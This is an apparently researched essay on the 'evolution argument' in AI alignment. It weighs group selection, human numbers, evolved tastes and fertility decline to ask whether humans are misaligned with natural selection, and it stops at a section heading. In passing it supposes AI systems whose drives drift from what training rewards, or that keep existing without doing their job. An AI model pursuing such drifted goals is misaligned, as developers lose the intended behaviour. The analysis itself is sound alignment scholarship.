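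Many biologists therefore regard group selection and inclusive fitness as two ways of counting the same change, but they disagree about which to use. In *Master Class*, a conversation with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Birch describes Gardner's view that kin selection is the richer theory because it better handles populations divided into classes, such as workers and queens. David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson begin their own summary with "Selfishness beats altruism within groups" and add that altruistic groups beat selfish ones.

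Birch (2019) makes a deeper objection in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, arguing that the agreement is statistical and leaves open what the causes are. Lehtonen gives the example of eyesight. Suppose sharp-eyed animals have more offspring only because they see better, and some groups happen to contain more of them. Those groups will have higher average fitness, so the equation's between-group term will be positive even though living in a group had no effect on how many offspring any animal had.

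A rival method, contextual analysis, avoids this mistake by estimating the effect of the group's average while holding the individual's own trait constant. Krupp shows that it leads to a different mistake when each organism is treated as a "group" of two gene copies. If one variant gets into more than half of its carriers' eggs or sperm, but all organisms have the same number of offspring, selection cannot be acting between organisms, yet contextual analysis indicates that it is. Krupp concludes that a formula alone cannot identify the level of selection, and that one also has to know whether the trait directly affects the individual's fitness or the group's.

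Few studies reject the equivalence outright. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of models in this field. Of the 68 that discussed the equivalence, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 53 qualified it and 3 rejected it.

The evolution argument does not depend on settling the causal dispute. Both methods give the same change in gene frequency, so analysing selection by group cannot turn a behaviour that selection disfavours into one that it favours. Groups matter to the argument only if competition between them was strong enough in human history for selection to favour sacrifices for people outside the family.

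### War among early humans

The economist Samuel Bowles has made the best-known case that group selection shaped human behaviour. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, argues that war was common and lethal enough that it could have favoured "parochial altruism", a readiness to help one's own group at a cost to oneself, joined with hostility to outsiders. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he works, biologists were sceptical mainly because most of them thought that human groups differ too little genetically for this to happen.

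Bowles had addressed that doubt in 2006 with data on living hunter-gatherers. Scientific American reported in *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* that members of many groups were related by "a bit less than cousins". Relatedness between cousins is ⅛, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours a sacrifice only if group members gain more than eight times what the altruist loses. Few everyday favours meet that condition, but helping to save the whole group in a fight might. Monogamy and sharing food beyond the family would also have made it easier for altruism to evolve, by narrowing the differences in reproduction within a group and so reducing the altruist's loss.

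Other researchers dispute both the genetics and the history. Langergraber and colleagues found that human groups differ from one another genetically about as much as chimpanzee groups do. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* cites this finding against the idea that unusually large genetic differences between groups explain why humans cooperate so much more. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* objects that conflict between groups is not unique to humans, since it also occurs in chimpanzees. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* describes a heated debate over how often foragers fought in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago.

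In the models of *The cancellation effect at the group level*, cooperation evolves much less easily when groups compete mainly with their neighbours, because a cooperative group's neighbours tend to be cooperative too. Real wars are often local. The Enga of Papua New Guinea, for example, fight within their own ethnic group.

Kin selection may be enough to explain bravery in war. Lehmann and Feldman modelled it this way and found that young men could evolve to take risks for the land or mates their group would win, even in large groups with low average relatedness. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* extends their work.

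The evidence for strong genetic group selection in humans is therefore suggestive at best. Even if Bowles is right, group selection would explain why people risk their lives for their group, and doing so would not be a failure by evolution's standard. But it would not explain why people have few children, because a group at war needs fighters and small families supply fewer of them. Competition between cultural groups may have more variation to act on. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* found that up to a fifth of the variation in cultural traits lay between ethnolinguistic groups in Kenya.

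### Cannell's argument from human numbers

Another reply to the evolution argument considers the success of the whole species rather than of groups within it. Jacob Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an example of alignment succeeding. He takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of human genes. By his estimate, if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He considers condoms and childless individuals irrelevant because only the total matters.

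Cannell also says that failure would have meant an intelligent species losing interest in reproducing and dying out, leaving ruins for us to find. No such ruins are known. He grants that we could not be here to look if our own ancestors had died out this way, but thinks we might still have found traces of other species. The absence of ruins is weak evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, it would also make sense if intelligent species were very rare.

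Cannell's figure for human numbers holds up. Conservationists estimate that chimpanzees and western gorillas each number a few hundred thousand in the wild. Today's 8.3 billion people outnumber a species of 300,000 by a factor of about 28,000, or 4.4 orders of magnitude. Humans have reduced the apes' numbers by hunting them and clearing their forests, but even if an ape species numbered a million, the ratio would be 8,300, just short of Cannell's figure. Most of this lead is recent, since estimates of the human population just before farming are usually a few million, perhaps ten times that of an ape species.

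Biomass shows a similar pattern. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and wild land mammals about 20 million. But its estimate for livestock is higher, at about 630 million tonnes. Cattle are numerous because people breed them, so a species' success need not reflect anything its members want or do well.

Human ingenuity has helped increase human numbers, sometimes by raising fertility directly. The anthropologist Karen Kramer describes in Sapiens how a gas-powered pump saved Maya women in the village of Xculoc about 400 calories a day that they had spent hauling water. Women then had their first child two years earlier, and those who started families after the machines arrived had significantly more children than earlier generations. In this case, a new technology did not lead people to behave in ways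 that lowered their fitness.

A random stranger's relatedness is zero in Hamilton's rule, so eight billion strangers add nothing to anyone's inclusive fitness, and human numbers are not a more complete measure of it. Cannell suggests otherwise in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with his main critic. He reasons that a person's genes overlap strongly with those of close kin and more weakly with everyone else's, so the measure can be extended to the whole species. Because strangers do not count, replacing personal with inclusive fitness does not support his argument, which needs a different objective.

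### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

The critic in that dialogue, who writes as TekhneMakre, replies that selection favours genes that increase their *relative* frequency, meaning their share of the gene pool, rather than large totals. He imagines two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse.

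This example uses a population of 1,000 that reproduces asexually, with one copy of the gene per carrier. Without A or B, everyone leaves one offspring and the population stays the same size. Carriers of A leave 0.1 more offspring than others, and each copy of A reduces every individual's offspring by 0.0004. With 100 carriers at the start, carriers leave 1 + 0.1 − 0.04 = 1.06 offspring and everyone else leaves 0.96. Gene B has the opposite effects, so carriers leave 0.94 and everyone else leaves 1.04. The table shows two such populations over time, one with each gene.

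| Generation | Carriers of A | Others | A's share | Carriers of B | Others | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10 | 161 | 533 | 23% | 48 | 1,210 | 4% |
| 20 | 209 | 247 | 46% | 20 | 1,383 | 1% |
| 50 | 248 | 13 | 95% | 1 | 1,495 | Under 0.1% |

Gene A takes over while the population falls towards 250. Gene B nearly disappears after helping the population grow by half. In each generation, the harm or benefit to the species falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so only the carriers' own gain or loss of 0.1 affects how common each gene becomes.

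TekhneMakre thinks his example depends on the environment supporting a fixed number of individuals, and that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to grow. He concedes too much, because neither population in the table has a fixed size and A still wins. A commenter on *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* more carefully says that relative fitness restates absolute fitness for populations of constant size, and that selection becomes more complicated when numbers change. For instance, crowding can change which traits are favoured, but that is different from selection favouring whatever makes the species numerous.

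Cannell objects that relative frequency is an absurd measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while becoming universal would get a perfect score. The example is a good reason not to call relative frequency "success", but it is not evidence that selection would stop such a gene.

### Selection at larger scales

Cannell's better answer is that selection between populations might stop gene A. A species consists of many partly separate populations, which contain smaller ones. If gene A ruins the population it takes over, neighbouring populations without it may replace that population. He cites organisms' defences against transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and retroviruses as evidence that selection at higher levels restrains selfish genes.

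This is the between-group term again, and it can be large enough to outweigh selection within populations. For that to happen here, ruined populations would have to die out and be replaced quickly, since A reaches nearly half of its population in only about twenty generations in the table. Few migrants could carry A into healthy populations. Critics of Wynne-Edwards set out much the same conditions in the 1960s. The defences against selfish DNA are also poor evidence for selection between species or populations. A gene that suppresses a harmful transposon benefits its own carriers, so it can spread by ordinary selection among individuals.

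TekhneMakre accepts that selection acts at several levels, but holds that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. During the dialogue, he stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because he came to think that evolution has no goals about the future. He now calls humans a case of "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects hard for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve another.

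Cannell did not change his mind, but his claim is more modest than his title suggests, because by success he means only that the outcome is not extinction or close to it. This is a fair test of the strong claim, which predicts disaster, and humans have passed it so far. TekhneMakre replies that power is useful for almost any purpose. People developed technology for their own reasons, and for now it has also produced more copies of their DNA. Their real aims show only in what they do once they no longer need those copies to get what they want.

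### Existence as the objective

Katja Grace (2024), who researches the risks of advanced AI, defends humanity's record on still broader grounds in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She accepts that people who cared about spreading their genes would use today's wealth to raise families of fifty. But she argues that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks. Humans look promising by that standard because they may spread to other galaxies, and she finds it surprising that a set of ancient urges brought them so close to such a narrow target.

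A standard this broad is easy to meet in many ways. Horseshoe crabs have been around since the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago, and the BJPS Review of Books, discussing *Human Success*, counts them as remarkably successful if persistence is the measure. A commenter on Grace's post argues that the history of life fits any number of objectives equally well. Selection might have been "for" copies of DNA, for copies of the same information in any medium, or for existence in general. The past can't show which of these is the true objective, because they differ only in their implications for a future in which people upload their minds to computers. The commenter suggests asking which of them most resembles the way people will train AI.

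That question counts against Grace's version. Developers want an AI system to do a particular job, and if it stopped doing that job, its being very good at continuing to exist would not reassure them much.

### When everyone has fewer children

If everyone has half as many children, each individual's relative fitness (its number of offspring divided by the population's average) stays the same, so no gene becomes more or less common relative to the others. Neither side in the dispute over human population size gives this much attention.

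If selection concerns relative frequency, critics of Cannell can't count a fall in birth rates shared equally by everyone as a failure to increase it. Such a fall is a failure only by Cannell's measure, the total number of people, which these critics reject. But by his measure, if everyone had too few children to replace themselves and the species shrank towards extinction, he would have to call that misalignment, although selection would have had nothing to act on. He comes close to noticing this when he remarks that a species whose members all reproduced at the same rate would not evolve, but he uses the remark only to explain why individual failures don't matter.

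Differences in family size matter more as families get smaller. An extra child raises a parent's relative fitness by ⅙ where people average six children, and by ⅔, four times as much, where they average one and a half. Provided the child does as well as other people's and doesn't reduce the help its parents give to relatives, having an extra child is now a much better way to spread one's genes than it used to be. So a general fall in births doesn't change gene frequencies, but it increases the relative fitness each person gives up by stopping at one or two children.

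## Theory: why evolution builds drives instead of a wish for fitness

Hardly anyone who stops at two children counts the lost relative fitness as a reason to have a third. That makes sense if selection never gave people a wish for fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) attribute the belief that organisms strive for fitness to a confusion of two levels. Natural selection looks a little like goal-seeking because it keeps whatever reproduces well, and some mechanisms in the brain really do seek goals. People can then easily assume that organisms pursue evolution's "goal".

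Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection produces adaptations, mechanisms that solved recurring problems in past environments. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, so its design can't anticipate the conditions it will meet. Its behaviour raises its fitness today only as far as the present resembles the past in the ways the mechanism depends on. They write that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. The wiki gives taste as an example. If taste adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

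Tooby and Cosmides argued against colleagues who looked for fitness maximization in present behaviour. Robin Dunbar had suggested that a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", might underlie the variety of animal societies. Austin Hughes thought that any biological explanation of a widespread behaviour should appeal to how that behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now.

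One critic of the phrase "adaptation-executer" compares it to calling the chess computer Deep Blue an instruction-executer, which is true, but the instructions are how Deep Blue tries to win. The comparison is fair for an animal in its ancestral environment. It fails in other environments because Deep Blue evaluates even new positions by how good they are for winning, whereas the tongue doesn't evaluate new foods by how good they are for fitness.

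### Tastes that make up for ignorance

This leaves open why selection did not produce a wish for descendants anyway. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an animal that wanted only descendants, and reasoned well about how to get them, would outcompete one distracted by a desire for food, provided the first animal understood the world perfectly.

In the model, an agent can accept or refuse an option, such as food. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it refuses, with probability q. Reproducing is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting the option is worth y in its own right, so an agent with y = 0 cares only about reproduction. The agent can't observe p and q directly, so it estimates them from signals. It accepts when its estimate of p, plus y, exceeds its estimate of q. Selection favours the value of y that leads to the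 most reproduction.

Let Δ be the true difference p − q and δ the agent's estimate of it. The best y satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The agent should be indifferent between eating and refusing exactly when the two are equally good on average. If it judges such close cases correctly, the best y is zero. Otherwise, the best y is a taste or distaste for the food that corrects the error.

In one of their examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always ⅓, but the agent's estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. The best y is ⅓. The table shows how often the agent eats with and without this taste.

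| Chance of reproducing if it eats | Better choice | Eats if y = 0 | Eats if y = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse | 10% of the time | 43% |
| 30% | Refuse | 30% | 63% |
| 50% | Eat | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | Eat | 70% | 100% |
| 90% | Eat | 90% | 100% |

The taste causes some harmful meals but prevents a larger number of harmful refusals. Averaged over all values of p, the agent that cares only about reproduction reproduces 50% of the time, and the agent with the taste 52.5%. An agent that knew q was ⅓ would reproduce 55.6% of the time, and the taste would not help it.

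Samuelson and Swinkels think that better beliefs, the obvious remedy, are much harder to evolve than changes in desire. A small mutation can make carrots a little more appealing, but building in the knowledge that carrots contain vitamin A, and what vitamin A does for a pregnancy, would take a vast number of coordinated changes. Nobody could learn it by trial and error in one lifetime, either. Likewise, selection can easily adjust the strength of sexual desire, but it can't so easily produce someone who knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time.

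On this account, the strength of a desire depends on how badly people would misjudge an action without it, not only on how important the action is. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it need no separate taste for courtship. The account also explains temptation. A hunter can judge fairly well whether today's hunt is dangerous, but after ten years of plenty he will be too confident that famine won't come. He therefore does better if his beliefs decide whether he hunts, but he finds it painful to leave a steak that is already in front of him. For the same reason, cashews are easier to resist in the pantry than on the table.

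Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give a formula for how drives can combine ancestral experience with an individual's own evidence. Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance from an ideal amount of food. Ancestral experience points to 10 units, the individual's own evidence points to 20, and the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. The best choice is the weighted average, 12.5. An individual that had only its own evidence and wanted only offspring would eat 20. If it also disliked straying from 10, and gave the squared distance from 10 three times the weight of the squared distance from 20, it would eat 12.5. Judging by its own evidence, it would expect fewer offspring from eating 12.5 than from eating 20, but on average it would have more.

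Rayo and Robson describe a hiker on Baffin Island who fears polar bears more than rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many of them. An inborn fear can decide whether to approach a bear because there is seldom a good reason to do so, whereas there are often good reasons to cross a river. Rayo and Robson add that the mechanism may no longer work well in modern conditions, with contraception as their first example.

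If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, people lack a wish for fitness because tastes for other things were a better way to make creatures reproduce when they understood little about reproduction. Yudkowsky instead treats the lack as a failure of training. People lack the wish on either account, so the weak claim holds. But Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation depends on our ancestors' ignorance, so it applies to AI systems only if they too cannot represent what their training rewards.

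### Happiness as a gauge

An animal can want something without wanting as much of it as possible. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as an imperfect tool for comparing options. It has a maximum and a minimum, and it can't register differences below a certain size.

An instrument like this works best when its range matches the plausible outcomes. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't feel a difference smaller than 0.1. If the scale has to cover anything from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, two plans that differ by fewer than 10 pieces feel the same. If it covers only the 40 to 60 pieces that are plausible today, the forager can tell apart plans that differ by 2. Rayo and Becker find that the best function in their model is even more extreme, a single step with full happiness above a reference point and none below it.

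The reference point has to move as prospects change. A forager can judge what is achievable from both past harvests and neighbours' harvests, so people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others. In the version of the model that Rayo and Becker work through, people even get used to their neighbours' success, so a permanent rise in it bothers them less over time. The "output" in the model stands for whatever served reproduction in the ancestral environment, including health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

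A parent with this kind of happiness would judge the family against expectations, so ten children would not bring ten times as much happiness as one. Where everyone has two children, two may well be enough. Psychologists find that people routinely expect more from their choices than they then enjoy, and Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that selection may also have produced this gap.

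### Partly moral preferences

Relatives come in with Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, who ask which preferences spread when individuals meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. Write π(x, y) for the payoff to someone who does x while the other does y. The preferences that resist invasion in their model have the form

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

The first part is the individual's own payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other person did the same thing. Alger and Weibull liken the second part to Kant's categorical imperative. The weight κ (kappa) is the degree of morality. Selection favours a κ equal to the "index of assortativity", which measures how much more often carriers of a rare preference meet one another than non-carriers meet them. For full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, the index is ½, the same as their relatedness.

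They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 5 each, and two who defect get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 2. A player with κ below ¼ always defects, and one with κ above ⅔ always cooperates. At κ = ½, the value for siblings, each cooperates two thirds of the time, and they average 4.56. A rare selfish type would always defect, but half the time its sibling would be selfish as well, so it would average only 4.33. A rare type that always cooperated would also do worse, averaging 4.5.

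Alger and Weibull point out that the formula is also the average inclusive fitness of a rare type in a population of others. Someone with these preferences does what inclusive fitness requires while thinking about what would happen if both people behaved alike, without needing to think about genes or relatedness.

Alger and Weibull take who meets whom as given. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), individuals choose their partners, and when they can't see one another's preferences, only strongly parochial preferences, which favour partners of the same type, can prevail.

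Such models provide only limited evidence about motives. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* explains that economists use a utility function as a mathematical summary of choices and do not take its maximization literally. Rayo and Becker come closest to describing a motive, because their model is about felt happiness.

### What a wish for inclusive fitness would require

Someone who wanted as many children as possible could at least count them, though a father would be less sure of his count than a mother. Someone who wanted inclusive fitness would also need to know how closely related each relative was, and how many children each relative had only because of this person's help. Nobody can see either of these. In the earlier example, Anna's loan made her brother's fourth child possible, but she could only guess that it had.

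People respond instead to cues that went along with kinship. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) say that a model of an evolved mechanism can explain the patterns in incest aversion and in altruism towards kin, and cite their 2007 study with Debra Lieberman. That study identified two cues to siblinghood: how long two people lived together as children and, for the older one, having seen their mother care for the younger as a baby. These cues can be wrong, since siblings who grow up apart lack them and an unrelated child raised in the same home may provide them.

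Evolution can fit people's response to a cue of kinship, such as growing up together, to how reliable the cue is, even if no individual could calculate this. Suppose that, in some ancestral population, 80% of the children someone grew up with were full siblings and the rest were unrelated. The average relatedness of a childhood companion was then 0.4, so Hamilton's rule favoured helping one whenever the benefit was more than 2.5 times the cost. Over many generations, selection among mutations that made affection for such companions slightly stronger or weaker could bring behaviour close to that threshold. No one would have to know what a biological sibling is or how often the cue was wrong.

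By Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning, inclusive fitness makes an explicit wish for fitness less likely than it would be if evolution's objective were simply offspring. Tastes work better than a wish for fitness alone wherever people misjudge close cases, and inclusive fitness adds two quantities that people are bound to misjudge. A simpler wish for offspring would sacrifice some inclusive fitness, because someone who wanted only children of their own would refuse to help a sister even when Hamilton's rule favoured it.

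Specialists disagree about which quantity an individual would be maximizing. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* argues that the formula Lehmann and colleagues label inclusive fitness is a version of the simple weighted sum, the double-counting method that Rubin warns against. It is hard to see how a brain could consciously aim at a total that experts compute in different ways, although brains can do things that theorists can't write down.

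The difference is probably modest, though. Ancestral humans could easily count their children, but they couldn't predict how a meal would affect how many they had, any more than they could predict its effect on their number of nephews. Inclusive fitness therefore makes a wish for fitness, which was already unlikely to evolve, somewhat less likely. This slightly weakens the evolution argument, because if selection had little chance of producing such a wish, its absence is poor evidence about how often a training process fails to produce the goal it rewards.

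### What Soares's offers test

Soares uses the thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* to test for this explicit wish. He expects some people to refuse to give up their enjoyment of scenery because an eye for beauty attracts mates, so he adds an adjustment that leaves you exactly as attractive as before. He then asks whether, in your remaining objections, you are estimating how many children you and your relatives will have or defending something you like.

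Soares concedes to his critics that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would already have made it. Given what Tooby and Cosmides argue, he concedes too much. Selection would have found changes that helped people's ancestors, but a slightly stronger desire for a third child might greatly increase fitness today.

His offers do test motive, but the economic models predict that people would refuse them even if their drives served fitness very well. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a person's behaviour does badly by evolution's objective.

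### Traits or molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, replies that people want something much closer to evolution's objective than Soares allows. It distinguishes a molecular gene, which is a stretch of DNA, from a Mendelian gene, which is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. Selection acts on Mendelian genes. If it favoured copies of the molecule, organisms could fill each cell with spare copies of their genome with few extra resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei.

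The post quotes defenders of the evolution argument who grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits but ask, "But genes, specifically?" On the Mendelian reading, passing on inherited traits is passing on genes. Most people want a future with many people like themselves, so the post concludes that most are at least somewhat aligned with evolution.

The point about molecules is correct, and it undermines Soares's question about children who move to silicon without their genomes. If those children still inherited your traits and passed them on, selection could still act on those traits, so a parent who still loved them would not be showing indifference to evolution's objective.

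The conclusion about what people want is weaker. The traits the post has in mind, human form and human abilities, belong to nearly everyone, while selection depends on variants that differ between people. A stranger's children would satisfy a wish for many future people with these traits just as well as one's own, but they add nothing to one's inclusive fitness. Parents also hope to hand down a faith, a trade or a love of music, and most would be content to do it by teaching.

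van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, offers a way to bring such wishes closer to the objective. He argues that a broader form of fitness has evolved, especially in humans, which also counts producing individuals who are merely similar in their observable traits. If so, a teacher with devoted pupils might be doing well. But this is a different quantity from Hamilton's, and Hamilton's is the one the evolution argument invokes.

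*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that no genome could reliably produce adults with such an abstract goal in every environment, so the goal's absence means very little. The economic models imply a weaker claim, that building such a goal would have been difficult and not worthwhile. A commenter on the post agrees about Mendelian genes but thinks that people reproduce far more than chance would predict and far less than they could. The commenter would probably call an AI system misaligned if it had the same relation to its training signal.

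### Many drives and changing criteria

In 2023 Kaj Sotala challenged the premise that selection optimised people for fitness. A breeder who likes light moths might start with 100, in which the light variant of a colour gene has a frequency of 60%, and raise that to 67.5% by letting the paler ones breed. He could then calculate that each copy of the light variant left 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant 32.5. But he was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he favoured it. Sotala thinks nature works the same way, selecting for different traits at different times rather than for one constant target. Selection favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities, and light ones when the air cleared.

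Some scholars hold views similar to Sotala's. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) covers four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether to define selection by differences in fitness or by the effects of traits.

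A commenter replied that the breeder could have chosen any colour arbitrarily, but natural selection doesn't favour colours arbitrarily. Birds ate the moths they could see, so dark moths survived and reproduced better in sooty cities and became more common there. Selection came to favour a different colour for the same reason it had favoured the old one. This seems the better description of natural selection, although it supports only the claim that the standard for comparing variants is constant, not that some quantity always rises.

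Sotala's second argument, which is independent of the first, is about what people want. Selection gave people desires for sex, for children and for looking after them, along with many others, and people still act on all of these. Sex never led automatically to surviving children, even before contraception. Babies die if nobody cares for them, and many foraging peoples have limited their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, have fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things, and that modern conditions have only changed how much each counts.

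The infanticide figures support his claim about motives. They are weaker evidence that people have always traded away fitness, because a mother who can carry only one small child may raise more children in the end by abandoning some at birth.

The commenter accepts that people still have their ancestral drives and regards this as the whole point of the evolution argument: the same drives lead to different results in new conditions. The effect is greatest for abstract drives. The urge to blink is nearly the same thing as blinking, so it can't lead to surprising new behavior. Curiosity, compassion and fear of death leave people to work out what to do. After thousands of generations in which nobody could eradicate a disease, these drives led people to eradicate smallpox. No new drive had appeared, but an observer who knew only how people had behaved until then would not have predicted the eradication.

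Sotala answers that people from the distant past would have understood. They hated disease too, and would have welcomed the doctors' work. Even a tribal warrior who despised office life might change his mind once he saw that it offered other ways to gain respect and power. Sotala thinks an AI system's makers would generally be happy if it extended its drives to new situations in such a recognizable way.

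But the warrior has the same drives as the office worker, so his approval shows only that human drives have lasted. In the comparison, an AI developer takes the place of natural selection, and the developer cares about what the drives bring about, not whether they feel familiar. Sotala answers that a developer can reward what they care about, as selection in effect did with love of one's children, and that this love has lasted well. He accepts the weak claim that a drive keeps operating after it stops serving its original purpose, and rejects only the claim that the result must be unrecognizable. Inclusive fitness gives him another example, since affection for brothers and sisters has lasted too. But neither kind of affection guarantees births, and a woman can love her sister and help her through law school without the sister ever having children.

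## Population records: fertility decline and the number of descendants

Births are the most direct evidence of how well people's behaviour serves their fitness, and they are becoming rarer almost everywhere. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held through her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The world's rate was almost 5 in 1950, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

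Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility has probably fallen below replacement in 2026, which did not happen even during wars or pandemics. The two estimates are closer than they sound, because replacement for the whole world is slightly above 2.1 births per woman, as more girls in poorer countries die before they can have children. The forecasts of when the population will peak differ more. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak in 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

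Saudi Arabia is the only one of the twenty largest economies with a total fertility rate above 2.1, according to UN estimates for 2026 listed in MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026). *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) gives the US rate as 1.6, a record low. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the ten years to 2025, according to the Russian news agency APN (2026).

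South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and has since begun to recover. It was 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and births in the first nine months of that year were 14.3% higher than a year earlier (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Deaths still exceeded births by 4,705 in September (Xinhua, *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September*, 2026).

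The total fertility rate exaggerates a decline when women are postponing births. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but the average age at which women have them rises by a tenth of a year each year. Some births that would have happened this year happen next year instead, so the rate falls to 1.8 even though nobody has a smaller family. It recovers when the postponement stops. Researchers can only be sure how many children people have in total once those people are too old to have more.

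### Who cut births first

Fertility began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century and in most of the rest of western Europe from about the 1870s. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a decline from more than four children per woman to about two, and say that Africa's decline began about three decades before they wrote.

Fertility often fell first among richer families. The leading families of Geneva and several European aristocracies were having fewer children generations before their poorer neighbours did. Later declines show a similar pattern. Among the Chilean women in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, who averaged 2.7 children, those of higher social position had fewer.

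There are exceptions. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* uses height as a sign of living standards and finds that shorter parents were more likely to stop having children early, perhaps because their budgets were tighter. The children of parents who stopped early grew up taller on average. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent worldwide fall in fertility has also occurred mainly outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. Thompson points out in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Tokyo now has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City or Bogotá.

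### Vining's problem

In 1986 Daniel Vining called the mismatch between social and reproductive success "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", the field that tries to explain human social behaviour by natural selection. If selection shaped people to turn resources into descendants, the rich should have more children than the poor, and everyone should have more children as countries grow richer. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) notes that successful men did have more children in a range of pre-industrial societies. In modern societies the link is weaker or reversed, and the lowest fertility on record has come with the greatest wealth.

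Twelve years later, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed whether researchers were "any closer to an evolutionary explanation" of the fertility decline, and set out three kinds of answer. Small families might increase fitness in the long run because children face stiffer competition. People might acquire a preference for small families through cultural transmission. Or low fertility might be maladaptive, because a psychology that evolved under older conditions is responding to new ones. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that behavioural ecologists seldom studied people in industrial societies partly because many assumed that such people do not maximise fitness.

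Pooling data from different populations may help explain the part of Vining's problem that concerns rich and poor. If townspeople are richer than herders and have fewer children, a sample that mixes the two can show richer people having fewer children, even if richer people have more children within each group. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* reports that, among women past childbearing, reproductive success was lowest in towns but increased with wealth in every region.

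The larger part of the problem remains, because nearly everyone in a rich country has far fewer children than they could feed, regardless of whether the rich have more children than the poor.

### The case for small families

Breeding as fast as possible is rarely the best strategy. Mace writes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that bred this way would not succeed in the real world. Offspring that get too little care may die or never breed, so a couple with two well-provided children might end up with more descendants than a couple with five neglected ones. This is the best argument that modern parents are doing well by evolution's standard, but for the first couple to have more grandchildren, their children would need to average more than 2.5 times as many children each as the second couple's.

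The number of grandchildren is the number of children times the average number of children each of them has. A couple with two children who each have two has four grandchildren. Having a third child would leave the couple with fewer grandchildren only if the extra sibling caused their children to average fewer than 1.33 children each, a drop of more than a third.

The advantage of having few children might take longer than two generations to appear. If parents with few children pass on money and education, and their descendants do the same, they could have fewer descendants than larger families at first but more later. Several theoretical models predict this. Testing them requires records of whole lines of descent.

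### Albuquerque and Uppsala

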